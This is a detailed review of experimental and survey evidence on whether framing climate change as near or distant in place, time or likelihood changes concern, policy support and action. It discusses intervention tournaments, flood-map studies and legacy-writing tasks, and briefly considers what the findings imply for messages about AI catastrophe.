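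Near messages had an average effect of 0.13 on attitudes, based on six samples, and distant ones 0.04, based on five. The true effect of near messages in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.10 and 0.36. Rode and colleagues warn readers to ignore estimates based on so little data, yet they list near messages among the most promising kinds, which seems too favorable. They found no reliable difference between message types overall. They also give no separate figure for how near messages affect worry, so the largest pool of attitude experiments lacks the most direct test of whether nearness raises concern.

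Misinformation and other sceptical messages had a much larger effect, −0.29. A single message can evidently change participants' minds, so brief texts and inattentive readers can't fully explain the small effect of the other messages. Part of the difference may be that most Americans already believed the climate was changing, which left more room to lower belief than to raise it.

The messages had similarly small average effects across the political spectrum, 0.09 for liberals and moderates and 0.07 for conservatives. But there were so few experiments on each kind of message that near messages could still affect liberals and conservatives differently without this showing up in the averages.

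### What counts as distance?

Van Valkengoed and colleagues call the survey evidence on distance and action mixed, while Langlais and colleagues report a fairly clear average correlation of −0.24. Both can be right if the link really varies from survey to survey. Chance is unlikely to explain many of the null results, because a survey of only 200 people would detect a correlation of −0.24 more than 90% of the time. Langlais and colleagues found that the strength of the link depended on the questions researchers asked and the kinds of distance they covered.

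The studies' questions about distance vary a great deal. Of the 19 articles that Maiella and colleagues reviewed, 12 covered distance in place and 12 distance in time, but only seven covered likelihood. Carmi and Kimhi used a single question for each kind of distance, while Wang and colleagues used an 18-item scale. Milfont and colleagues used census areas to work out how far 5,815 New Zealanders lived from the coast, and did not ask about felt distance. People who live beside the sea may not think about it, so this measure is closer to stated distance than to felt distance.

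Keller and colleagues found similar variety in how 25 questionnaire studies measured distance. Almost half measured all four kinds, and four studies measured only one or two closely related kinds. More than half of the studies combined several kinds into a single score, which hides any differences between them. Some researchers asked about time in years, while others used phrases such as "distant future", which could mean 2040 to one person and 2200 to another.

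Some questions are ambiguous. Several studies asked whether the effects of climate change fall *mostly* nearby or *mostly* far away. A person who expects floods at home and droughts abroad might deny that the effects are mostly nearby, and would then score as distant despite feeling threatened at home. Errors like this usually weaken a correlation, while questions that partly measure scepticism strengthen it. The true link between felt distance and action could therefore be stronger or weaker than −0.24.

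Maiella and colleagues' review is the most favourable to the idea that nearness leads to action, and its design may be part of the reason. They excluded papers that examined other psychological influences on behaviour, and late in the process dropped six studies because they related distance to other variables. Such studies can often show whether values or scepticism explain a link. Most of the articles they kept were surveys, not experiments.

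### What the reviewers disagree about

All of these reviewers acknowledge conflicting results, and none who pooled or counted the experiments found that near messages reliably increase action. They disagree partly about what felt distance is. Keller and colleagues see it as changeable, since people in interviews moved between local and global, or present and future, within one conversation. Langlais and colleagues favour treating it as a stable outlook. If they are right, we should expect a two-minute video to change it about as little as it would change someone's politics, which would help explain the experiments' weak results.

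The researchers also recommend different approaches. Langlais and colleagues would keep trying to make climate change feel closer, using better methods, and would also help people act on their intentions. Van Valkengoed and colleagues would instead tell people how many others already see climate change as happening here and now, because people who think nobody else cares may do less themselves. Newell would focus instead on making low-carbon choices cheaper and convincing people that their actions matter.

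Messages had larger effects when they reduced several kinds of distance at once, which is the best argument for trying again. But this comparison is between experiments, which may have differed in other ways, such as how long or vivid the messages were. The finding would also be hard to apply to AI catastrophe, because writers can't choose its date or likelihood.

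## How do proximizing messages compare with other messages in large trials?

An intervention tournament tests many messages in one large experiment, with the same control group and outcome measures, so it compares them more fairly than pooling separate studies does. In a tournament covering 63 countries, a task meant to make climate change feel close raised belief in it more than ten other tasks did, but also seemed to make people do less of a tedious task that paid for trees. In a later American tournament, some tasks raised people's intentions to act, apparently without making climate change feel any closer.

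### Eleven tasks in 63 countries

Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues report the first tournament in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). They invited researchers to propose ways of encouraging climate action and chose 11. They randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage by Charles Dickens.

People in the distance-reducing group first read that climate change "is already affecting every region across the world". They then read about two recent disasters in their own region, which for Americans were the record heat wave of 2021 and hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017. Next they ticked the parts of their lives that climate change affects, from a list that included food production, health and the economy, and learned that all of them were correct. Finally they wrote a few sentences about how this would affect them, their friends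 and family, and their community, imagining it happening today.

The table shows how this group compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Measure | Distance-reducing task | Most effective task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | agreement with four statements, 0 to 100 | up 2.3 points | the distance-reducing task |
| Policy support | agreement with nine measures, such as carbon taxes, 0 to 100 | up, but hardly among sceptics | writing a letter to a future generation (up 2.6 points) |
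| Sharing | willingness to post a climate fact about meat and dairy | up, as with the other tasks | reading "doom and gloom" facts (up 12.1%) |
| Tree planting | pages of a number search completed, 0 to 8 | apparently down | none beat the control group |

Under the researchers' model, there is a 94% chance that the true effect on belief is between 1.6 and 2.9 points.

"Belief" here is closer to concern than the word suggests. Only one of the four statements was about whether humans cause climate change. The others were that climate change is a serious threat to humanity, that it is a global emergency, and that action is necessary to avoid a catastrophe. The scale measures how serious people think the danger is, but not how much they worry about it, because someone can agree with all of these statements without worrying.

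Average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, so it could rise by at most 14.3 points, and the task raised it by about a sixth of that. The effect was largest among people who were unsure, and the task also raised belief among people who started below 35.

It is harder to say whether nearness caused the rise. The task began by stating that there is "no doubt that humans are the main driver of climate change", nearly the same as one of the belief statements, so some people may have repeated what they had read. That can't be the whole explanation, because another group read that 99% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming, and their belief rose less. But that group saw only a sentence and a pie chart, while the distance-reducing group read about disasters, took a quiz and wrote about their own lives.

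Some of the competing tasks also presented climate change as near. The "doom and gloom" text warned of terrors "within the lifetime of a young adult today", and a patriotic text told Americans that floods and wildfires already threatened their homes. Because the tasks combined several elements, the tournament can show that one task did better than another, but not which element was responsible.

### Why did people plant fewer trees?

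Vlasceanu and colleagues wanted an outcome that took more effort than moving a slider towards "extremely accurate" or saying that one intends to drive less. They showed people pages of 60 numbers and asked them to find every number with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each completed page, up to eight, and people could stop whenever they liked.

None of the 11 tasks got people to complete more pages than the control group did. Four seemed to reduce the number of pages completed: the distance-reducing task, the "doom and gloom" text, an invitation to work together, and the letter to a future generation.

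These tasks also took the longest. The control group had to spend only ten seconds on the Dickens passage, while the interventions could take up to about five minutes. Someone who had set aside 15 minutes for the survey and spent five describing floods had less time and patience left for searching through numbers.

To test this explanation, Vlasceanu and colleagues compared the groups again, allowing for the time people had spent on their task. Five tasks now appeared to increase tree planting, including the patriotic text and the message about scientific agreement, but the distance-reducing task did not. Some tasks still had negative effects. The main text does not name them, so the distance-reducing task may still have reduced tree planting.

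The adjustment is also rough, because people decided how long to spend. Someone who spent a long time writing may have been conscientious, and would have searched more pages anyway, or may have taken a break.

The measure made a fall easier to detect than a rise, because 53.1% of people in the control group completed all eight pages. No message could have improved their scores, but a tiring one could have lowered them.

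Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that messages about terrible consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile. That would be a bigger problem for advocates than lack of time, which a shorter message could fix. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the distance-reducing task was both long and grim.

Another possibility is that people who had just backed climate policies felt that they had done their part. The researchers doubt this because, in every group, people who supported policies more strongly also planted more trees. But people who care about the climate tend to do more of both, so this pattern would appear even if backing a policy made each person a little less willing to plant trees.

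In a linked experiment, academics and members of the public tried to predict these effects on Americans. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules did, such as assuming that nothing would work.

### Imagining the future

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 tasks on 7,624 American adults, and two kinds did especially well. They recruited only people who believed in climate change, because they wanted to know why so many believers do not act.

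In the guided-imagination task, people pictured a scene from the future and wrote about it. The four versions varied whether the future was a bad one that climate action could have prevented or a good one that climate action had brought about, and whether it happened to the participant or to a fictional character.

In the letter task, people chose a child or teenager they knew and wrote a letter for that person to open as an adult in 2050. They described what they were doing about environmental problems to leave that person a habitable planet. The 63-country tournament used a very similar letter, but people imagined a child then under five reading it as an adult in about 2055.

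Sinclair and colleagues measured intentions by asking people whether they would do each of 12 actions more or less in future, on a scale from 1 to 7. The actions included eating vegan meals, flying less, donating and contacting representatives. They adjusted for how often people already did these things.

Six of the 17 tasks raised intentions. Imagining oneself in a bad future had the largest effect, closely followed by the letter. Imagining a fictional character in the same bad future also raised intentions, but by less. Neither version of the good future had a clear effect.

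The four imagination tasks come closer to isolating one kind of distance than anything in the 63-country tournament. The two tasks about bad futures differed only in whom the future happened to, and the personal one did better, as advocates of near messages would expect. But the researchers compared each task only with the control group, so the difference between the two could be chance. Imagining a good future for oneself was just as personal but did not clearly raise intentions, which suggests that personal closeness does little without a threat.

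The most surprising result was that none of the tasks mainly about the future reduced how distant people said climate change felt in time, place or social terms, including the two tasks that raised intentions most. The researchers had expected thinking about the future to make climate change feel closer.

The messages did change other feelings. People who imagined themselves in a bad future became angrier and more afraid, and thought the risk was higher. Those who wrote letters felt more anger, hope and determination. Writing the letter also produced one of the two largest increases in self-efficacy, the belief that one can act. The other came from listing personal benefits of climate action, such as better health or lower bills, which also raised intentions. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that emotion and self-efficacy explain the results better than distance does.

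The study may have missed a difference in perceived distance because the researchers asked about distance last, after everyone had read five news headlines and three petitions about climate change. This material may have made climate change feel closer to the control group as well. But it did not hide the differences in emotion, so it would have had to affect distance in particular.

The reported result also leaves out likelihood, the fourth kind of distance. People who imagined themselves in a bad future saw more risk, perhaps partly because they thought harm was more likely. If so, the task did bring climate change closer in that respect.

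The evidence for emotion and self-efficacy is indirect too. The tasks that changed these feelings also tended to raise intentions, but Sinclair and colleagues did not randomly assign anger or confidence, so something else in the tasks could have caused both changes. For instance, people who have just written to a child about their efforts for the planet would find it awkward to say they plan no further efforts.

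The results may also not apply to sceptics. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) added back the people they had excluded for their beliefs. Among strong sceptics, the letter's estimated effect on intentions was close to zero, and the effect of imagining a bad future was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Very few participants were that sceptical, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

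### Is reducing distance necessary?

Researchers draw different lessons from these tournaments. Nobel and Hiscox (2025) cite the 63-country results in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* as evidence that making climate change feel closer is still a promising approach. They point to the distance-reducing task, which raised belief most, and to the letter, which raised policy support most and, they think, reduced social distance. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that reducing distance may not be necessary to motivate action.

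The case for the letter is the weaker of the two. Sinclair's team used almost the same task and found that it did not reduce social distance. The letter also asks people to think about a world some 30 years away, which is hardly near in time. Vlasceanu gave a simpler explanation in Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). She said that "thinking about one's children and their futures" was what had mattered. People can care a great deal about a child's future without feeling that it is close.

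The distance-reducing task is better evidence, but Vlasceanu and colleagues did not measure how distant climate change felt afterwards, so we do not know whether the task made it feel closer.

Sinclair's results, by contrast, suggest that intentions can rise while felt distance stays the same, so reducing distance may not be the only way to motivate people. But the task did not reduce distance, so the results can't show what effect reducing it would have. Doing so could still be useful, even if it is unnecessary.

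The trials also differed in their outcomes and participants. In the 63-country tournament, the clearest benefit was in belief, and some participants were sceptics. Sinclair's team studied the intentions of people who already believed. Both sets of results are consistent with the idea that evidence of nearby harm helps persuade people who are unsure, while those already persuaded need anger or confidence to act.

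Some of these tasks would be easier to adapt to AI catastrophe than others. The distance-reducing task depends on recent disasters in the reader's region, and no AI catastrophe has happened anywhere. Imagining oneself in a bad future doesn't require a past disaster, and neither does writing the letter. But most people have done nothing about AI risk that they could describe to a child, and the letter task might just remind them of that.

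### Real letters and donations

Neither tournament found a task that increased action that takes effort or money. No task increased it in the first, and the second measured only intentions. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 tasks on 31,324 Americans, who could donate real money to climate organizations and write their representative a letter, which the researchers would deliver. The control group watched a four-minute video about tying knots, so the time spent by the control and other groups was much more similar than in the trial whose control group read Dickens.

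The task that resembled the distance-reducing one was a quiz about how climate change affects households. People guessed whether it affected things like energy prices and their income, learned the answers, and wrote about the problem that would most disrupt their own lives. They then read about actions they could take and how effective these were. The task raised commitments to fly less and eat less beef by six percentage points (*d* = 0.26), the largest increase of any task. However, these were only promises, and the advice may have mattered as much as the information about personal effects.

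Other messages did best at increasing public advocacy and donations. A message that collective action works and feels good raised public advocacy, such as signing up for newsletters or promising to join a march, by ten points (*d* = 0.30). An appeal to keep America's natural places pure increased donations the most.

Writing a letter to a child raised financial advocacy, which combined donations with commitments to leave banks that fund fossil fuels, but it did not raise political advocacy. Goldwert and Vlasceanu report in the supplement to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* that people assigned to write to a child were less likely than the control group to write to their representative in support of climate action. A patriotic text like the one in the 63-country tournament made people more likely to write to their representative.

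Both differences may be due more to who quit the survey than to the tasks' effect on motivation. The published standard errors match an analysis of everyone assigned to each group, so people who quit before they could write must have counted as not writing. The last column below excludes people who never reached the questions about action.

| Task | Assigned | Reached the questions about action | Wrote in support, of all assigned | Wrote in support, of those who reached the questions |
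|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knot-tying video (control) | 1,739 | 1,383 | 34% | 42% |
| Letter to a child | 1,733 | 1,194 | 30% | 44% |
| Patriotic text | 1,743 | 1,529 | 39% | 44% |

The three groups are almost the same when people who quit early are left out. Nearly a third of the letter-writing group had dropped out by then, and those who remained may have been unusually committed, so the last column is not a fair test of the letter either. But an advocate who asks the public to write 100 words to a child would also lose many people, probably more than the study did, because nobody would be paying them to finish.

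## Do messages about local impacts work, and does attachment to a place matter?

Messages about local impacts can make climate change feel more relevant, but they have a poor record of making people more concerned or more supportive of climate policy. A precise local forecast can even lower concern, because many people learn from it that their own homes are safe.

Local messages are still standard advice. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* recommends them because people who see an issue as local are more likely to worry about it and support policies on it. This is a correlation, and people's politics could explain it as easily as nearness could.

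Some also argue that local harm divides people less. Sightline Institute's *Climate Change in My Back Yard* (2011) describes an experiment by Hart and Nisbet in which messages about local victims were less likely to split people by party than messages about distant ones. The Real Good Center's *For action on the climate, keep your messages local* reports that Wiest, Raymond and Clawson found that describing impacts on people's own state raised support for action among Republicans and Independents.

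### Cardiff or Rome

Spence and Pidgeon (2010), in *Framing and Communicating Climate Change*, gave 161 psychology students in Cardiff about 900 words on the effects of climate change. Half read about Britain and South Wales and saw a map of Cardiff showing sea level rises of five and ten metres. The others read about continental Europe and saw a map of Rome, which the researchers chose because its coast and flooded area looked similar to Cardiff's.

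| Average rating out of 5 | Local version | Distant version | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal relevance of the information | 3.13 | 2.75 | 0.49 |
| Severity of climate change | 3.81 | 4.04 | −0.35 |
| Fear | 3.37 | 3.19 | 0.28 |
| Attitude to limiting climate change | 3.78 | 3.60 | 0.20 |

Only the first two differences were statistically reliable. Students found the local version more relevant, but it made them think climate change was less severe. Spence and Pidgeon had predicted this. British people tended to think that climate change would hit other countries harder, and some looked forward to better weather at home, so a text about Britain drew students' attention to the part of the problem they thought was mild.

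Fear and attitudes were both slightly higher with the local version. The experiment was small enough that it could easily have missed a real difference, so it can't rule out an effect of local messages on either.

They also varied whether the text described what people would lose through climate change or what they would gain by limiting it. The text about losses frightened students more (3.45 against 3.10), but the text about gains gave them a more favourable attitude to limiting climate change (3.84 against 3.54). This was equally true whether the text was about Cardiff or Rome. So even if a local message frightens people, it may not win their support.

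Other researchers have had mixed results with policy support. According to a World Bank blog, Shwom, Dan and Dietz found that people who read about regional impacts supported climate policy no more than people who read about national ones. In *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015) concluded that earlier tests had not shown the expected benefits for policy support or individual action.

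In *Environmental actions, support for policy, and information's provision*, Binelli and Loveless (2025) report more encouraging results from an experiment on a representative sample of American adults. They compared forecasts of local climate change with information about local changes that had already happened. The forecasts increased environmental action and policy support the most, whichever party people preferred. This supports the use of local messages but fits poorly with the theory that nearness makes them work, because a change that has already happened is more certain, and in that sense nearer, than a forecast.

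Local messages may also put some people off. In *Local is not always better*, Schoenefeld and McCauley (2015) randomly assigned 99 residents of Vermont, a US state where climate change threatens the skiing industry, to read about local impacts, global impacts or neither. The researchers expected the local version to motivate people who care a lot about status and power, because it showed a threat to incomes like theirs. Instead, these people cared less about climate change after reading about Vermont than similar people did after reading about the rest of the world (McCauley and Schoenefeld, 2015, *Is local always better for climate communication?*). The researchers suspect that the people who read about Vermont felt threatened. But each group had only about 33 people, few of whom can have cared strongly about status, so the result could easily be chance.

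### Why can a flood map lower concern?

In the clearest case of a local message lowering concern, Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel showed a random subset of their 2,201 respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area a map of projected flooding in their own zip code. Those who saw it became less concerned about sea-level rise, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern*.

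This could happen even if everyone read the map correctly. Suppose that a zip code has 1,000 households, that the sea will flood 100 of them, and that every household starts with a concern of 2.5 on a 4-point scale. The map shows 900 households that they are safe, and their concern falls to 2.0. The other 100 learn that they will be flooded, and their concern rises to 3.5. Average concern falls from 2.5 to (900 × 2.0 + 100 × 3.5) / 1,000 = 2.15. A vague warning that "the Bay Area will flood" would have left all 1,000 households unsure whether their own homes would flood.

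Two details of the Bay Area results fit this explanation. Concern fell less in zip codes that faced extreme flooding, where fewer people could see on the map that their homes would stay dry. It also fell mainly among people who accept climate science, who were probably already more worried and more inclined to believe the map.

In a later experiment, reported in *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities*, Mildenberger, Marlon and colleagues surveyed people in California, Florida, Virginia and New Jersey who lived near the edge of the area projected to flood by 2100. They marked each person's own house on the map. Some Californians instead received information about how flooded roads would lengthen commutes.

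| Information | People | Change in expected personal harm (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Map | homes just outside the flood zone | −0.50 |
| Map | homes inside the flood zone | −0.33 |
| Longer commutes | Californian sample | +0.23 |

People whose homes were inside the flood zone also became less worried, though they should have become more worried if reassurance were the whole explanation. This result is less certain, because the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.63 for the fall. Perhaps some were still reassured because they lived near the edge of the zone and could see dry land close by. Others may have thought they would be dead or living elsewhere by 2100.

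The distant date can't be the only reason, because the information about commuting was also about 2100 and it raised concern. Mildenberger told Coast Reporter, in *Are sea level rise maps sinking people's belief in climate change?*, that the maps draw attention to one small part of the problem. Residents who look for their own home may stop thinking about the roads, sewers and local businesses they also depend on. The commuting information showed them one of those other losses. The extra journey time, as much as 20 minutes in some neighbourhoods, is trivial next to losing a house. But it would also affect people on high ground, many of whom had probably never thought about it.

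Homeowners also have a financial reason to reject a map that makes their property look unsafe. In a study of Florida homeowners reported by PreventionWeb, those who saw flood maps were no more likely to believe that their homes could flood or that rising seas would reduce local property values. Most homeowners across the political spectrum denied any risk to their property values, and Republicans reacted most negatively to the maps.

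### Do local messages create activists?

*Climate Change in Your Backyard* does not support the claim that messages about near climate impacts led 11% more Californians to write to policymakers. Climate Advocacy Lab makes that claim to organizers in its summary of the paper.

In *Climate Change in Your Backyard* (2021), Sparks ran an experiment on 604 Californians, who saw a map of projected temperatures in California, a map of the whole world or no map. Neither map reliably changed how likely people said they were to protest, donate, join a group or post about climate change, and neither affected whether they accepted an offer to contact their member of Congress. People who already felt that climate change was close said they were more likely to act, but seeing the California map did not raise that likelihood. Sparks suggests that earlier survey questions had already made everyone think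 about climate change, or that the future date on the map offset the nearness of the place.

The 11 is a difference in percentage points from a separate experiment on 609 Americans. Each person picked the country's most important problem from a list that included unemployment, gun control, immigration and the environment. Everyone then learned that they could write a short message to their member of Congress, and half also read "Please tell them how [selected issue] affects you personally." In that half, 37% wrote a message, compared with 26% of the others, a relative increase of about 42%. With roughly 300 people in each half, the true difference could plausibly be from 4 to 18 points.

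This is a large effect for one sentence. But the sentence doesn't mention place or time, and most of the issues on the list were unrelated to climate change. The sentence also includes a request to write and a suggestion of what to say, which could increase the number of messages without making any issue feel closer.

### Is caring about a place different from living near it?

A place can be near someone without mattering much to them. A woman in Leeds may care more about the Greek island where her grandparents live than about a town 20 miles away, so a message about floods in that town may concern her less than one about floods on the island. Psychologists call the emotional bond between a person and a particular place "place attachment". Many, including Scannell and Gifford, whose work Nobel and Hiscox draw on, expect people to be more willing to protect places they are attached to.

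In an experiment with 114 students at a coastal university in the southern United States, messages about local effects encouraged environmental action more than messages about global effects did. Students who felt more connected to their surroundings also saw more risk and intended to do more about it. Researchers can't randomly assign that connection, though, and students who feel it may care more about nature in general.

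Data on real votes suggest something similar. *Rising Seas, Rising Concerns* (2026) combines large American surveys with precinct results for climate-related ballot measures. People in places exposed to sea-level rise were more likely to believe in climate change and to be willing to act on it. An earlier version of the research found that this link was strongest among people firmly attached to their communities, not those with the most money at stake. These findings seem to conflict with the map experiments, but watching the tide come up your street for ten years is very different from looking at a map for a minute. People also choose where to live, so exposure to sea-level rise may not have caused the difference in their views.

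Elias Keller, who also led the systematic review of psychological distance, tried to separate caring about a place from nearness to it in *Helpful Abstraction, Barrier to Urgency, or Both?* (2023). Keller uses the term place affinity for how people relate to a place, including how familiar it is, how similar its inhabitants seem and how much they care about it. People can consider a problem serious without worrying about it, and in a survey, those with more affinity for places hit by climate change were more concerned about climate change but did not worry about it more.

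Keller then ran an experiment in which people read about a flood in a country they were likely to have either high or low affinity for. The two groups' emotional reactions differed, but their perceptions of climate risk, policy support and behaviour did not. People seem able to feel more for victims in a country they care about without concluding that they themselves are in more danger. However, the experiment compared foreign countries, so it does not show how people would respond to a flood in their home town.

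### Protecting a house and cutting emissions

Local information should be more useful for adaptation (preparing for the effects of climate change) than for mitigation (limiting climate change). Suppose that clearing the gutters halves the chance that a bushfire destroys a house worth $500,000. If the owner thinks that chance is 0.2% a year, clear gutters are worth $500 a year to them. If a message convinces them that the chance is 1%, clear gutters are worth $2,500 a year. The same message gives them no comparable reason to fly less, because one household's emissions make almost no difference to the local fire risk.

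Nobel and Hiscox tested a local message about adaptation in December 2023. An Australian bank emailed 12,985 customers who owned homes in bushfire-prone parts of New South Wales. Every email explained how to prepare a home for fire and linked to more advice. For about half the customers, the subject line and header named their suburb, as in "prepare your property in <suburb> in case of bushfires".

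Of the 6,461 customers who got this version, 62 clicked the link (0.96%), compared with 31 of the 6,524 who got the general version (0.48%). Naming the suburb doubled the rate, but added only about one click per 200 emails. Nobel and Hiscox had planned to use visits to the page as a main outcome, but switched to clicks because the bank's system missed many visits. The system recorded 19 visits from customers who got the suburb version and 4 from those who got the general version.

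It is less clear that the suburb's name made fire feel closer. The text of both emails told customers that their property in that suburb might be in a bushfire-prone area, so both groups received the same local information. The suburb's name in the headline may have caught people's attention or made the email look less like an advertisement. Nobel and Hiscox did not measure worry, how distant fire felt or place attachment, and they do not know whether anyone cleared their gutters.

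The flood maps offer some further support for the idea that local information is suited to encouraging adaptation. Residents inside the flood zone became more supportive of flood insurance after seeing the map, even though they expected less harm to themselves. They did not become more supportive of limits on building in flood zones, which would cost more. In the Bay Area experiment, people who saw the map were just as willing to pay for adaptation as before. Local information can apparently help people choose a sensible precaution without making them more worried.

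Thinking about oneself may even make people less favourable to mitigation. Spence and Pidgeon asked all their student participants to judge mitigation twice, once in purely personal terms and once as members of society. The students judged it more favourably as members of society (3.87 against 3.56).

The evidence that local messages affect adaptation and mitigation differently is still weak, because it comes mostly from comparing separate studies. When Brügger, Morton and Dessai asked their 80 students about both, the text about Britain made little difference to either. Binelli and Loveless also found that local forecasts increased support for green policies, many of which are presumably about mitigation. If the difference is real, local messages about AI catastrophe are less promising, because households have no simple way to protect themselves from it, as they do when they clear their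 gutters to prepare for heavy rain.

### When should local information raise concern?

A local message should raise concern when it is worse than its readers expected. The commuting figures showed Californians a loss that few of them had probably considered. The map of Cardiff, by contrast, concerned a country whose residents already expected others to suffer more, and most flood maps show more dry homes than wet ones. Good news lowers concern, as a reassuring map does. According to the Real Good Center, Wiest and colleagues found that mentioning moderate local benefits of climate change led people of every political affiliation to judge the problem less severe, both locally and nationally.

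The kind of loss probably matters too. Damage to roads or water supplies also affects people who live on safe ground, so a message about it reassures fewer of them than a message about individual houses. People whose savings are in their houses have a reason to dispute a warning about those houses, but little reason to dispute one about traffic.

Brügger and colleagues add that for a local message to work, the place has to mean something to the reader, and the reader has to feel able to do something about the threat. Nobel and Hiscox tried to meet both conditions in their emails. The conditions are plausible, but neither has strong experimental support. Keller's readers responded emotionally to the country that meant more to them but didn't judge the risk differently. The bank's customers all received the same advice, so we can't tell from the emails whether that advice mattered.

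Readers' expectations are much easier to check. Before writing a local message, a campaigner could ask a few dozen residents how badly they think their area will fare. If most expect worse than the forecast, an accurate local message is likely to reassure them.

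## Can a distant framing raise support for long-term policy?

In two experiments, prompting people to think about their children increased their support for climate taxes. There is much less evidence that describing the harm itself as far away increases support.

A distant framing could help for four reasons. Abstract thinking may lead people to weigh a policy's goal more heavily than its cost. Severe harm to distant or vulnerable people may move readers more than mild harm at home. Thinking about their descendants, or about how they will be remembered, may give people a motive beyond self-interest. And a later date leaves time for a policy to work. Only the argument about descendants has direct experimental support, and one large test did not support it. The argument about time fits some results among American conservatives, and the other two are mostly conjecture.

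### New York in 2066

In *Here and now, there and then*, Rickard, Yang and Schuldt (2016) wrote mock news stories about a "departure date", after which a region's climate will be unlike anything in the recorded past. The stories gave the date as 2020, 2047 or 2066, and the place as New York City or Singapore. The participants were 193 people in New York State and 183 in Singapore, with average ages of about 20 and 22, according to Maiella and colleagues. Each person read one of the six stories and rated their support for climate policies on 12 questions.

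Rickard said in a radio interview that the study's stories about climate change had little effect overall on policy support or perceived risk (University of Maine, *MPBN interviews Rickard about climate change communication study*). But American conservatives supported policy most after reading about New York in 2066, which was near in place but far in time (University of Maine, *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*). The stories made less difference to American liberals and to Singaporeans.

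This is weak evidence for using a late date. The study split 193 Americans among six stories, so about 32 people read each one. If a quarter of them were conservative, each story had about eight conservative readers, and a comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about one standard deviation either way. One of the six stories would also have scored highest by chance even if none had any effect. Yang said that the study needed replication (Gambini 2016, *Changing the message could help communicate dangers of climate change*).

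The date was also less distant than it looks. Someone who was 20 when the study came out will be about 70 in 2066, so many of these readers could expect to see the changes themselves.

### A distant harm and a long view

Describing a harm as distant doesn't necessarily make readers think about the long term, and they can think about it even when the harm is near. A reader can dismiss a flood in 2066 as somebody else's problem, while a parent can worry about how next year's flood will affect the rest of their child's life.

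Thinking about the long term may make a distant harm feel closer. In the second Australian survey by Wang and colleagues, people who gave more weight to future consequences felt less distant from climate change (a correlation of −0.53) and were more willing to make sacrifices for the environment (0.42). So if an experiment succeeds by encouraging people to think ahead, that isn't a reason to present the harm as further in the future.

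Many people may already be more willing to wait for a policy's benefits than campaigners suppose. In *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, researchers asked people to choose between policies that differed in several ways, including how soon their benefits would arrive. People only slightly preferred earlier benefits.

### Would abstract thinking make people care less about cost?

Keller and colleagues explain that construal level theory implies people give more weight to their values and less to costs when an issue seems distant. For example, picturing climate change as remote might lead someone to see a carbon tax more as a way to protect the planet and less as a higher fuel bill. However, the theory has a poor replication record.

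But the theory supports a distant framing only if the policy is distant as well as the harm. In Todorov and colleagues' experiment on promotional campaigns, the uncertain event was the campaign itself. If a message warns of drought in 2085 but calls for a tax next year, the cost of the tax is still near.

Relying on values also helps only when those values favour the policy. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people's intentions matched their environmental attitudes more closely when they imagined a distant situation. Distance should therefore make environmentalists keener to act and sceptics less keen. Brügger, Morton and Dessai saw a similar pattern among sceptical students who read their distant text.

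In the Perth experiment by Wang's team, asking students *why* rainfall was changing, instead of *how*, had no reliable effect on their willingness to make sacrifices for the environment or on whether they picked a Fairtrade chocolate. But the "why" questions didn't lead students to choose more abstract descriptions of everyday actions, so the experiment can't show whether abstract thinking would have affected either outcome. It also didn't measure policy support.

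### Are people more moved by distant victims?

Wang and colleagues summarize a British survey by Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon in which people who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned and more prepared to save energy. But people who thought it would affect developing countries were also more prepared to save energy. Sympathy for the victims could explain this, or these people may know more about climate change. People who follow climate news are more likely to have heard that poor countries face severe harm, and they may save energy for other reasons.

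The Cardiff experiment comes closer to testing this. Its text about Europe made climate change seem more severe but did not improve attitudes to limiting it. Messages about distant victims may also divide people by party, as Hart and Nisbet found.

A proper test would need four messages, for example about a heatwave that kills either ten people or 10,000, in either the reader's own city or a distant one. If readers were moved more by 10,000 distant deaths than by ten nearby, that would show that severity matters. To show that distance itself helps, the 10,000 distant deaths would also have to move readers more than 10,000 deaths in their own city, which seems unlikely.

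This is a reason to describe the worst harm wherever it falls, which for climate change is often in another country. Human extinction would be equally severe everywhere, so this is no reason to describe it as distant.

### Do people act for their descendants?

Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, asked about half of 312 Americans to write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. Compared with the others, who wrote nothing, the essay writers then expressed stronger intentions to act on climate change (*d* = 0.36) and offered more of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity, an average of $3.34 against $2.31 (*d* = 0.34).

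These are large effects for an essay that took six and a half minutes and did not have to mention the environment. But the donations cost participants little. If only one participant won the bonus, as in the team's pilot study, offering an extra dollar cost each person about a third of a cent on average. Some people may also have quit rather than write an essay, leaving a more conscientious group. The same may have happened when Goldwert and colleagues asked people to write to a child.

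The desire to leave a legacy probably does not explain most of the effect either. The essay raised that desire by 0.27 standard deviations. In the pilot study, people whose desire was one standard deviation stronger had intentions 0.29 standard deviations higher. The increase in desire should therefore have raised intentions by 0.27 × 0.29 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the effect the team found. The desire may have been stronger just after the essay than when the team measured it some minutes later, but it would have had to fade a great deal to account for the difference.

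*Valuing the Future* (Gazmararian, 2024) reports two experiments that measured policy support, which Zaval and colleagues did not measure. In the first, half of 2,006 American adults were asked to think about their children, or to imagine having some. Their willingness to give something up for the next generation rose by 0.17 standard deviations, and they became more willing to pay higher taxes to combat climate change.

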